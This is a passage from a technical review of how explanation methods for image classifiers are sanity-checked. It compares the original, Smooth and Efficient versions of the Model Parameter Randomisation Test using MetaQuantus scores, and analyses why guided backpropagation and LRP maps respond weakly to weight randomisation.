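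The implicit normalisation brings back a problem from the original test. The bins stretch from the lowest score to the highest, so one pixel can set the scale for all the others. For example, 10,000 scores drawn from a normal distribution have an entropy of about 3.98 in 100 bins. Raising one of them to 40 standard deviations above the mean makes each bin almost six times as wide, so most scores fall into a few bins and the entropy drops to about 2.24. If two maps are otherwise almost identical, the test score is 0.78 when only the trained network's map contains such a pixel and −0.44 when only the random network's map does.

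Dividing the map by its root mean square, as Hedström and colleagues do for SSIM, would have no effect here because the bins adapt to the map's range at any scale. Setting the outermost bins at fixed multiples of the root mean square, and counting more extreme scores in them, would reduce the problem but add another setting to choose.

### Cost, and a similarity test at the same price

Efficient MPRT needs two explanations per image, one before randomisation and one after. The table compares this with the other tests for VGG-16. The last column is for integrated gradients with 20 steps.

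| Test | Explanations per image | Gradient calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Original MPRT, layer by layer | 17 | 340 |
| Smooth MPRT, 50 copies, layer by layer | 850 | 17,000 |
| Efficient MPRT | 2 | 40 |
| Original MPRT, full randomisation only | 2 | 40 |

The last two rows require the same amount of computation. Skipping the intermediate layers saves computation, removes the need to choose a layer order, and avoids the structure that intact layers preserve. An experimenter can get all these benefits and still compare the maps with SSIM or a correlation. Measuring complexity is needed only to avoid the pairwise comparison, which also helps with noise.

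Comparing random networks with each other, as in *GNN-VIEW*, is another way to control for that advantage. With one trained network and five random ones, each input needs six explanations, which give five trained-random similarities and ten random-random similarities. Both groups of similarities are 1 for an edge detector and about 0 for pure noise, so neither method shows a gap between the groups, and neither is counted as responding to training. If the trained network's map marks the espresso and the random networks' maps all mark the baboon, the trained-random similarities are low and the random-random similarities are high. This gap shows a change that the histogram would not show.

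The control fails when random networks have nothing in common. In a linear model, the gradient maps of two random versions are as unrelated to each other as they are to the trained version's map, so there is no gap even though the gradient is a perfect explanation. Efficient MPRT is defined with a single random network, so using several would also make it more reliable. This would still take far less computation than Smooth MPRT.

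Hedström and colleagues suggest combining their two tests in future work, because they rely on different mechanisms. The combination would separate some of the cases that each test gets wrong on its own. An edge detector has high similarity and no rise in complexity. A clean map that moves to other pixels has low similarity and no rise, and so does pure noise. The experimenter can tell the last two apart by running the method twice on the unchanged network or by using an occlusion test.

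## Are the modified tests more reliable?

Efficient MPRT ranked random maps lower than the original test did, but random maps are only one control. Researchers generally do not have the correct explanation for each image a neural network classifies, so they cannot check directly which test ranks the explanation methods correctly. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced MetaQuantus, a procedure that measures how consistently an evaluation metric behaves, not whether it is right. In 2024, Hedström and colleagues used it to compare the original MPRT with their two variants.

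### How MetaQuantus scores a metric

A metric here is any procedure that gives an explanation a quality score, so all three versions of MPRT are metrics. MetaQuantus perturbs the image or the network and records how the metric's scores change. Since nobody can check whether an explanation is correct, MetaQuantus classifies perturbations by their effect on the network's prediction, which can be checked. For a classifier, a perturbation is minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it changes.

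The input perturbation test adds uniform noise to the pixels, for example between −0.001 and 0.001 for a minor perturbation and between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one. The model perturbation test multiplies every weight by a random number from a normal distribution with mean 1 and a spread of, for example, 0.001 or 2.0. MetaQuantus perturbs the trained network before MPRT does its own randomisation, so MPRT compares explanations of the perturbed network with explanations of a random one.

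After a minor perturbation, a good metric should give similar scores and rank the explanation methods in the same order. Hedström and colleagues call this noise resilience (NR). After a disruptive perturbation, the scores should change and become worse, which they call adversary reactivity (AR). They measure each property in two ways, which gives four components between 0 and 1.

The first pair, intra-consistency (IAC), compares the scores before and after each of $K$ perturbations using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This statistical test checks whether paired values have shifted systematically up or down. Its p-value is the probability of a shift at least as large as the observed one if there were no systematic change. With $p_k$ as the p-value for perturbation $k$,

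$$\mathrm{IAC}_{NR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ \text{(minor)}, \qquad \mathrm{IAC}_{AR} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ \text{(disruptive)} .$$

The second pair, inter-consistency (IEC), uses scores averaged over the $K$ perturbations. $\mathrm{IEC}_{NR}$ is the share of all combinations of image and explanation method in which the method keeps its rank after minor perturbations. $\mathrm{IEC}_{AR}$ is the share in which the score worsens after disruptive ones.

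Suppose three methods score 0.76, 0.86 and 0.66 on one image, where higher is better. They rank second, first and third. If minor noise changes the scores to 0.84, 0.83 and 0.66, the first two methods swap places and one of the three ranks agrees, so the image contributes 1/3 to $\mathrm{IEC}_{NR}$. If disruptive noise instead changes the original scores to 0.50, 0.90 and 0.40, two of the three get worse, so the image contributes 2/3 to $\mathrm{IEC}_{AR}$.

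The meta-consistency (MC) score is the average of the four components:

$$\mathrm{MC} = \frac{\mathrm{IAC}_{NR} + \mathrm{IAC}_{AR} + \mathrm{IEC}_{NR} + \mathrm{IEC}_{AR}}{4} .$$

The published comparisons average it once more, over the input and model tests.

### What an MC score of 0.6 means

A useless metric can reach the middle of the scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Hedström and colleagues tested two deliberately bad metrics. One always returned the same scores, whatever the image, network or explanation. The other drew random scores from one distribution before the perturbation and from a different one after it. The third row of the table shows the calculated result for a metric that draws random scores from the same distribution each time.

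| Useless metric | $\mathrm{IAC}_{NR}$ | $\mathrm{IAC}_{AR}$ | $\mathrm{IEC}_{NR}$ | $\mathrm{IEC}_{AR}$ | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant scores | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Random scores, new distribution (input test) | 0.015 | 0.983 | 0.248 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Random scores, same distribution, two methods | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

An MC score of 0.6 is therefore only 0.1 above that of a metric that ignores its input.

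The top of the scale is also unreachable for almost any real metric. If minor noise moves the scores slightly, up as often as down, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so $\mathrm{IAC}_{NR}$ averages 0.5. A metric with perfect values on the other three components would then have an MC score of 0.875. The 2023 results fit this calculation, as 15 of the 20 ImageNet values of $\mathrm{IAC}_{NR}$, from ten metrics and two tests, were between 0.45 and 0.60.

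P-values can also put precise metrics at a disadvantage. A tiny shift in the same direction on every image gives a very low p-value, even though it makes no practical difference. For example, one of the ten metrics computes the entropy of an explanation map. In the input test on MNIST, its rankings never changed under minor noise ($\mathrm{IEC}_{NR} = 1.000$), but its $\mathrm{IAC}_{NR}$ was 0.009. P-values also depend on the number of images. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation typically gives a p-value near 0.5 with 50 images and about 0.002 with 1,000. This makes MC scores from data sets of different sizes hard to compare, but it doesn't affect comparisons between metrics tested on the same images.

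### The 2024 comparison

Hedström and colleagues compared the three tests on the four pairs of network and data set from their benchmark. For each pair they used four randomly chosen sets of explanation methods:

- M2: Gradient SHAP and integrated gradients;
- M3: the absolute gradient, LRP with only positive contributions, and gradient times input;
- M4: the gradient, GradCAM, LRP-ε and guided backpropagation;
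- M5: guided backpropagation, Gradient SHAP, GradCAM, LRP-ε and the absolute gradient.

They used $K = 5$ perturbations and repeated the whole procedure three times. The table gives the mean MC score and its standard deviation.

| Data and network | Set | Original MPRT | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | M2 | 0.550 ± 0.030 | 0.608 ± 0.111 | 0.690 ± 0.051 |
| | M3 | 0.600 ± 0.048 | 0.580 ± 0.006 | 0.740 ± 0.036 |
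| | M4 | 0.539 ± 0.019 | 0.555 ± 0.015 | 0.653 ± 0.046 |
| | M5 | 0.597 ± 0.012 | 0.623 ± 0.004 | 0.618 ± 0.012 |
| Fashion MNIST, LeNet | M2 | 0.594 ± 0.088 | 0.613 ± 0.119 | 0.625 ± 0.002 |
| | M3 | 0.653 ± 0.058 | 0.610 ± 0.083 | 0.717 ± 0.012 |
| | M4 | 0.617 ± 0.033 | 0.643 ± 0.005 | 0.677 ± 0.091 |
| | M5 | 0.647 ± 0.057 | 0.680 ± 0.023 | 0.626 ± 0.064 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | M2 | 0.523 ± 0.043 | 0.533 ± 0.060 | 0.548 ± 0.032 |
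| | M3 | 0.650 ± 0.050 | 0.649 ± 0.051 | 0.651 ± 0.047 |
| | M4 | 0.637 ± 0.053 | 0.688 ± 0.052 | 0.630 ± 0.041 |
| | M5 | 0.597 ± 0.043 | 0.613 ± 0.041 | 0.610 ± 0.039 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | M2 | 0.576 ± 0.045 | 0.608 ± 0.042 | 0.577 ± 0.047 |
| | M3 | 0.691 ± 0.045 | 0.658 ± 0.054 | 0.709 ± 0.047 |
| | M4 | 0.673 ± 0.057 | 0.678 ± 0.050 | 0.646 ± 0.052 |
| | M5 | 0.639 ± 0.039 | 0.651 ± 0.050 | 0.628 ± 0.023 |
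| Average | | 0.611 | 0.624 | 0.647 |

Efficient MPRT has the highest mean in nine of the 16 settings, Smooth MPRT in seven and the original in none. Each variant beats the original in 12 settings, but both beat it in only eight. Smooth MPRT scores lower than the original in all four settings that use M3, and Efficient MPRT does so in four settings that use M4 or M5.

Most of Efficient MPRT's advantage comes from the small greyscale images. With LeNet, it averages 0.668, compared with 0.614 for Smooth MPRT and 0.600 for the original. On ImageNet, Efficient MPRT averages 0.625, Smooth MPRT 0.635 and the original 0.623, so Efficient MPRT and the original are practically equal. Both also average 0.62 with M5, the largest set of methods.

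The 2024 paper cites the earlier finding that the choice of explanation methods has little influence on MC scores. In this table, however, the scores depend more on the choice of methods than on the choice of test. The original MPRT on ResNet-18 scores 0.576 with M2 and 0.691 with M3, a difference of 0.115, while the average difference between Efficient MPRT and the original is 0.035. The two methods in M2 are closely related, which may explain M2's low scores on ImageNet. If two methods are about equally good, a little noise can swap their ranks, and $\mathrm{IEC}_{NR}$ counts this harmless swap as an error.

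### Are the differences larger than the noise?

The standard deviations are mostly around 0.04 or 0.05, larger than the average gap between either variant and the original. The leading test beats the runner-up by more than the larger of their two standard deviations in only three settings. All three use LeNet, and Efficient MPRT leads in each. By the same criterion, Efficient MPRT beats the original in five settings and Smooth MPRT beats it in one.

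Small gaps could be real, because averages over many settings are steadier than single results. But the 16 settings are not independent, because they come from four pairs of network and data set, and the sets of methods overlap. Efficient MPRT's average gain over the original is about 0.10 on MNIST, 0.03 on Fashion MNIST and 0.01 on VGG-16, and slightly below zero on ResNet-18. Smooth MPRT's gain is smaller on average but more even, between 0.004 and 0.02 on all four pairs.

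Three repetitions also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For normally distributed results, a 95% confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate, so the value of 0.002 for Efficient MPRT on Fashion MNIST could be due to chance. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that not all the differences are statistically significant. They add that overlapping scores are expected from such similar tests and do not mean that more repetitions are necessary. More repetitions would still make the means more precise, which would help to show whether one test is better than another.

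For ResNet-18 with M3, the table gives 0.709 for Efficient MPRT and 0.691 for the original, but a supplementary figure gives 0.700 and 0.705. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. With the figure's values, Efficient MPRT would lead in eight settings instead of nine, and the original would lead in one. The discrepancy has little effect on the averages, but it shows how close the tests' results are in some settings.

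### What the comparison left out

MetaQuantus requires a single score per image, so Hedström and colleagues evaluated the original and Smooth MPRT only on fully randomised networks, which they expected to help both tests. The order of randomisation and the features preserved by intact layers therefore had no effect on the results. The comparison covers only how the three tests score the same change, so it cannot show whether avoiding those two problems makes Efficient MPRT more reliable.

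Results from 2023, when Hedström and colleagues averaged rank correlations over all the layers, provide a rough check on the layer-by-layer version. The original MPRT's average MC score was 0.697 in 2023 and 0.645 in 2024 on ImageNet with ResNet-18, 0.583 and 0.572 on MNIST, and 0.570 and 0.628 on Fashion MNIST. The two studies used different explanation methods, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of full randomisation. But the differences are as large as those between the three tests, and the 2023 score was higher on ImageNet and MNIST but lower on Fashion MNIST.

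Hedström, Lapuschkin and Höhne developed the modified tests with one co-author in the 2024 paper, and they are also among the six people who developed MetaQuantus, the method used to judge those tests. Their code is public, so others can repeat the comparison, but an independent team might have chosen different criteria.

### Reliability and validity

Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric need not be valid, just as a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is consistent but wrong. For example, a metric could multiply the network's probability for the class being explained by a fixed number for each method, such as 1.0 for GradCAM and 0.9 for the gradient. Minor noise barely changes the probability, so the methods keep their ranks. Disruptive noise changes the predicted class, so the probability of the original class almost always falls. This metric's MC score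 would be close to 0.875, above every value in the 2024 table, although it never uses the explanation map.

A sound test can also score poorly. In a linear model, the gradient map is the list of weights. It is unrelated to the map from a random model, so its similarity score in MPRT is near zero. If the weights are multiplied by random numbers, the gradient map becomes the new list of weights, which is still unrelated to a random model's map. The score should stay near zero, because the gradient depends on the weights as fully as before. MetaQuantus counts this as the test failing to react. Because the scores would differ only by chance, $\mathrm{IAC}_{AR}$ and $\mathrm{IEC}_{AR}$ would both be about 0.5.

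The 2023 results for the original MPRT partly fit this pattern. When Hedström and colleagues disrupted the weights of the ImageNet network, $\mathrm{IAC}_{AR}$ was 0.563 and $\mathrm{IEC}_{AR}$ was 0.541. On MNIST digits pasted onto small photographs, the values were 1.000 and 0.344, so the scores clearly changed but became worse in only about a third of cases. The requirement that scores become worse rests on an idealised metric that recovers an explanation method's true quality. Hedström and colleagues concede in the appendix that this assumption may fail in practice and that each metric would need its own proof.

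This could affect the comparison between the variants. If disrupting the trained network makes its maps more complex, there is less room for complexity to rise during the test, so Efficient MPRT's score falls, as $\mathrm{IEC}_{AR}$ requires. A similarity score need not fall or rise under the same disruption. Part of Efficient MPRT's advantage could therefore come from its formula rather than from evaluating explanations more reliably. The 2024 paper plots the four components but does not analyse this possibility.

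Hedström and colleagues suggest a related reason why metrics based on randomisation or small input changes had the highest MC scores in 2023. These metrics already include random perturbations in their definitions, which may make them more stable and more reactive. If so, they score highly partly because they resemble the procedure that evaluates them.

### Efficient MPRT on satellite images

A different team has since tested Efficient MPRT with MetaQuantus. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) evaluated ten metrics on three collections of satellite images. They trained a ResNet-50 on BigEarthNet and a ResNet-18 each on DeepGlobe and Five Billion Pixels. An image in these collections can have several labels, such as forest and farmland. For the meta-evaluation they drew 512 images and again used five perturbations and three repetitions.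 (They call the metric simply "MPRT", but their formula is the one for Efficient MPRT.)

Efficient MPRT had a mean MC score of 0.68 over the three collections, tying for second place with average sensitivity, which measures how much a map changes on average when the image changes slightly. A metric based on the largest such change came first with 0.79. Two metrics that check whether a map highlights the labelled region scored 0.51 and 0.52, close to the 0.50 of a constant metric. This fits Klotz and colleagues' explanation that if one class fills the whole image, every map lies inside the labelled region, so the score cannot change.

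The result supports the claim that Efficient MPRT is fairly consistent outside the original benchmark. It does not show that Efficient MPRT improves on the original MPRT, because the study included neither the original nor Smooth MPRT. The score of 0.68 is higher than the 2024 average of 0.647, but the images, networks and explanation methods were different.

The study also provides evidence about validity through a control in which every pixel's score is random. The table gives the Efficient MPRT scores, where higher is better. Occlusion is an explanation method that hides one patch of the image at a time and records how far the prediction falls.

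| Explanation method | BigEarthNet | DeepGlobe | Five Billion Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| GradCAM | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Occlusion | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| LRP | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Random maps | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Random maps scored higher than at least one real method in every collection, and higher than two on DeepGlobe. The formula for Efficient MPRT should give random maps a score near zero, so the published scores are probably on a different scale. If that scale keeps the scores in the same order, any method that scored below the random maps produced simpler explanations after randomisation. This is plausible for LIME, which returned constant maps for a fully random ResNet-50 in *Playing the network backward*.

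Average sensitivity is a clearer example of why metrics shouldn't be chosen by MC score alone. Its MC score matched Efficient MPRT's 0.68, but it gave random maps the best score on DeepGlobe and Five Billion Pixels. Klotz and colleagues recommend finding the most reliable metrics first and then using them to choose an explanation method. Following this advice with average sensitivity would have meant choosing random maps on two of the three collections.

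Klotz and colleagues say Efficient MPRT is reliable because it focuses on the weights, which makes it largely independent of the kind of image. But its score can depend on how much of the image a class covers. Reporting the scores separately for images with small and large labelled areas would show how strong this effect is.

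## Is guided backpropagation insensitive to the weights?

Guided backpropagation is the best-known failure under the original test, yet it ranked above the gradient-based methods under Efficient MPRT. Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation's maps did not change, however many layers they randomised. In their radiograph example, maps from a trained and a random Inception v4 were indistinguishable. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still used the method as their example of a sanity-check failure.

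Part of the 2018 evidence came from faulty code. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, obtained different guided backpropagation maps and confirmed a bug in the original implementation. The bug kept the guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps identical for early layers. This probably explains why the 2018 maps hardly changed whichever layer was random, while the maps in the later bottom-up experiments changed considerably. The radiograph comparison may have the same fault if it used the same code. But Sixt and colleagues, using other software, found that the maps did stay identical when only the last layer of VGG-16 was random. This independently supports the claim about upper layers, though the 2018 results for lower layers are unreliable.

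### How the method reproduces the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. They begin with a small random network that has one layer of convolutional filters $w_i$, a ReLU and a layer of output weights. Let $y_j$ be the $j$-th patch of the image and $V_{ij}$ the weight that connects filter $i$ at that patch to the chosen class. The class score is

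$$S = \sum_{i,j} V_{ij}\,\max(0,\; w_i \cdot y_j) .$$

The gradient and guided backpropagation then send these amounts back to patch $j$:

$$\text{gradient: } \sum_{i \text{ active}} V_{ij}\, w_i, \qquad \text{guided backpropagation: } \sum_{i \text{ active}} \max(0, V_{ij})\, w_i .$$

A filter is active only if $w_i \cdot y_j$ is positive, so every active filter resembles the patch to some degree. The gradient adds about half of the active filters and subtracts the other half, so the resemblance cancels and noise remains. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative output weights and only adds, so the resemblance builds up. If all weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$, the average contribution per filter is

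$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \times \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j \rVert} .$$

The first factor is the average of $\max(0, V_{ij})$, and the rest is the average filter, counting inactive ones as zero. Both the filters and the output weights are random, but the result is the patch itself, scaled to unit length. Putting the patches together gives an approximate copy of the image, whichever class the user asks about. (Because of the scaling, dark and bright areas come out more even than in the original, so the copy would not be exact even with unlimited filters.)

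The averaging works well only if the filters are small, because the number of filters needed for a given accuracy grows with their size. Nie and colleagues estimate that, for filters of 3 by 3 pixels with three colour channels, at most about a thousand are needed to keep the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters gave a recognisable picture, while a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller version of the image, a fully connected network did not match the result from 64 convolutional filters.

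For trained networks, Nie and colleagues give an argument but no proof. Trained filters in the first layer tend to detect edges, so patches without edges activate few filters and drop out of the map. Higher convolutional layers remove more patches. They then argue that every unit in VGG-16's first fully connected layer would send back almost the same map. Guided backpropagation combines these near-copies with non-negative weights, so the result is the same map at a different scale. Their evidence that the units would send back such similar maps is that the weights of two units had very similar histograms, but units can have similar histograms even when their corresponding weights differ.

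Their experiments on VGG-16, which used a photograph of a tabby cat, support the conclusion better. They loaded trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. When the whole network was random, the guided backpropagation map reproduced every fine detail of the image. As they loaded more convolutional layers, the map lost more of the background. Once all the convolutional layers had their trained weights, it made almost no difference whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. Randomising only the first convolutional layer made the map blurry, and randomising only one in the middle left much of the background visible. The map therefore depends on the weights, mostly those in the convolutional layers, and more on the early ones than the late ones.

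### Why upper layers can lose their influence

Sixt and colleagues found a related problem in several forms of LRP. Their main theorem concerns the $z^+$ rule, the form of LRP that uses only positive contributions. Written with matrices, the map is

$$r_0 = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r_n ,$$

where $r_n$ holds the score for the class and each $Z_l$ holds the shares for one layer. None of the entries is negative, and this makes the upper layers lose influence as follows.

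1. The columns of $Z_1$ are lists of non-negative numbers. As arrows, they span a cone.
2. Each column of $Z_1 Z_2$ is a sum of the columns of $Z_1$ with non-negative weights, so it lies inside that cone.
3. Every further matrix narrows the cone, until all columns point in almost the same direction $c$.
4. The product is then close to a rank-one matrix $c\gamma^T$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed list of weights. Whatever relevance $v$ arrives from above, the result is $(\gamma \cdot v)\,c$. The upper layers can change only its size or sign, and normalising the map removes the size.

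In this example, each layer has two units, and every layer divides relevance in the same way. The first unit sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit sends 40% and 60%. The two starting points in the table could represent two different classes.

| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
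| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers, the two explanations are practically identical.

The theorem describes an infinite product, but the narrowing can be fast. When Sixt and colleagues simulated random non-negative matrices similar in size to those of VGG-16, the columns became identical, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow the process because distant parts of an image share no connections at first. The theorem excludes matrices whose limit has a zero column or two orthogonal columns.

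To measure convergence in real networks, they replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, passed both down to the input and computed the cosine similarity of the results. They did this for 200 images with five random vectors each. In the table, $\alpha$ is the weight an LRP rule gives to positive contributions and $\beta$ is the weight it gives to negative ones.

| Method | Does the theorem apply? | Measured convergence |
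|---|---|---|
| LRP-α1β0 (the $z^+$ rule, also used by Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop) | Yes | Among the fastest |
| LRP-α2β1 | No | Cosine similarity of at least 0.99 |
| LRP-α5β4 | No | Considerable on ResNet-50, weaker on VGG-16 |
| Basic LRP rule | No | None |
| DeepLIFT | No | None |
| Guided backpropagation | No | Cosine similarity of at least 0.99 |

The theorem does not cover the basic LRP rule or LRP-ε, because their matrices have negative entries. It does not cover guided backpropagation either, because the backward ReLU makes the calculation non-linear. Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory of guided backpropagation.

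DeepLIFT gives the best evidence that negative relevance matters. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that influence, DeepLIFT converged too.

The upper layers can still have some influence when cosine similarity is high, because in convolutional layers the similarity is measured separately at each image location. One popular combination uses the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and an $\alpha\beta$ rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomisation changed its maps mainly by making whole regions stronger or weaker, while the fine detail within each region stayed the same. Such a map may correctly emphasise a dog over a cat, but the lines within the dog are little evidence of what made the network choose that class.

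### LRP after full randomisation

*Playing the network backward* provides more recent figures. It randomised all the convolutional and linear layers of three networks and compared the maps of 565 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. It covers several relatives of guided backpropagation but not guided backpropagation itself. The first number in each cell is the rank correlation of absolute scores, and the second is the HOG similarity. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

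| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 / 0.009 | 0.148 / 0.134 | −0.003 / 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 / 0.101 | 0.233 / 0.214 | 0.010 / 0.038 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 / 0.348 | 0.277 / 0.424 | 0.272 / 0.362 |
| GradCAM | −0.007 / 0.069 | 0.020 / 0.072 | Not tested |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 / 0.457 | 0.250 / 0.393 | 0.165 / 0.300 |
| LRP-γ | 0.092 / 0.370 | 0.254 / 0.130 | 0.027 / 0.234 |
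| LRP-α2β1 | 0.299 / 0.535 | 0.217 / 0.344 | 0.454 / 0.469 |

The paper leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues' warning that similarity can stay misleadingly high because structure from the input survives randomisation. The same warning applies to the measures the paper kept. Absolute values may again account for much of the rank correlation for integrated gradients and LRP-ε. On the HOG measure, LIME and KernelSHAP reached about 0.86 for VGG-16, because the patches they score follow edges in the image.

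These figures do not show the sharp divide that Sixt and colleagues found. On both convolutional networks, LRP-ε has a higher rank correlation than LRP-α2β1, although only LRP-α2β1 converged in Sixt and colleagues' measurements. The results are compatible because convergence makes a map insensitive to the upper layers, but the lower layers still determine the direction $c$, so the map can change once they are randomised too. The transformer result needs more caution because the test left the model's normalisation layers, embeddings and part of its attention mechanism as trained.

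The paper also compares the backward passes themselves. It treats each one as a distribution of routes from the class score to the pixels, and measures the distance between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. For both the gradient and LRP-α2β1, the distance between the trained and randomised networks levelled off near the value for two unrelated random networks (0.94 to 1.00), yet some of the maps stayed similar. A method can therefore use the weights throughout its calculation but lose most of their effect when it adds up the routes at each pixel. The paper does not count this in the method's favour, because a developer sees only the map.

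### What the occlusion tests add

Binder and colleagues obtained a very different ranking when they changed the image instead of the network. They replaced patches of the image with the matching patches from a blurred copy, in the order each explanation suggested, and tracked the predicted probability. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants substantially outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. It is not obvious why a method that ignored the model completely would do so well.

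*Playing the network backward* found a similar gap with a test that replaces the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour. On VGG-16, LRP-ε did best on this test, although it kept the most rank structure after randomisation. On the transformer, the class score over the first 20% of replaced pixels averaged 6.97 for LRP-α2β1 and 8.08 for the gradient (lower is better). The two papers are not fully independent, since both come partly from the same Berlin institutes and several members of Binder's team helped to develop LRP.

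Binder and colleagues used blurred patches to keep the altered images closer to natural ones, but blurring may introduce its own bias. Blurring a patch of clear sky changes almost nothing, while blurring the outline of a bird removes a lot of information. The test may therefore give high scores to any map that marks edges, including one computed without using the network. Running an edge detector through the same test would show how much of guided backpropagation's advantage comes from this effect.

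Another test, ROAR, deals with unfamiliar images by removing the highest-ranked pixels and then training a new network on the altered images. Sixt and colleagues cite earlier results in which guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did equally badly on ROAR, worse than a random ranking. This weakens the case for guided backpropagation but isn't conclusive, because the new network may learn to use features that the original network ignored, or infer the object's shape from the gaps left by the missing pixels.

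### Do the results conflict?

Most of these results are compatible if guided backpropagation depends on the lower layers and only slightly on the upper ones. Top-down randomisation starts with the layers that hardly affect the map, so similarity stays high, whereas bottom-up randomisation destroys the early filters first, so similarity falls.

The same account may explain guided backpropagation's high rank under Efficient MPRT. Suppose the trained filters blank out 70% of the pixels, and the scores at the other pixels have a histogram entropy of 3.0. The entropy of the whole map is then about 1.5. If random filters let the entire image through, the entropy rises to 3.0 and the method scores about 1.0, well above the limit of 0.18 for a noisy gradient map. Guided backpropagation could therefore outscore the gradient because randomisation removes its filtering, even if its maps never distinguish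 one class from another.

Whether they distinguish classes is a separate question, which researchers can test without randomising anything. Nie and colleagues computed maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The average distance between the two maps was much smaller for guided backpropagation than for the gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. (Some of the gradient's change could be noise, which does not make the other map's lack of change less of a problem.)

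Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class and a random class on 200 images. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converged and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Noise could have lowered the second group's scores, but it cannot explain scores near 1. In a picture of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, LRP-α1β0 gave practically the same map for both animals.

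The two-object control seems to contradict this, because guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for a network trained to ignore the baboon. But that control compared networks with different weights, rather than explanations of two classes from the same network, and fine-tuning can train the lower layers to filter out the baboon.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more favourably, arguing that they represent the input information a network uses in its decision rather than a score for each input. It notes that such methods have helped to detect spurious correlations. On this view, a map can be useful even if it is the same for every class. Such a map still cannot show which class a given piece of information supports.

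How much that matters depends on the task. Sixt and colleagues give the example of explaining an Alzheimer's diagnosis from a brain scan, where local, low-level features may be enough and the image contains no competing evidence. A photograph of a bird on a branch is harder to explain. Guided backpropagation might show that both the bird and the branch get through the convolutional layers, but a developer could not tell from the map which of them raised the score for the species.
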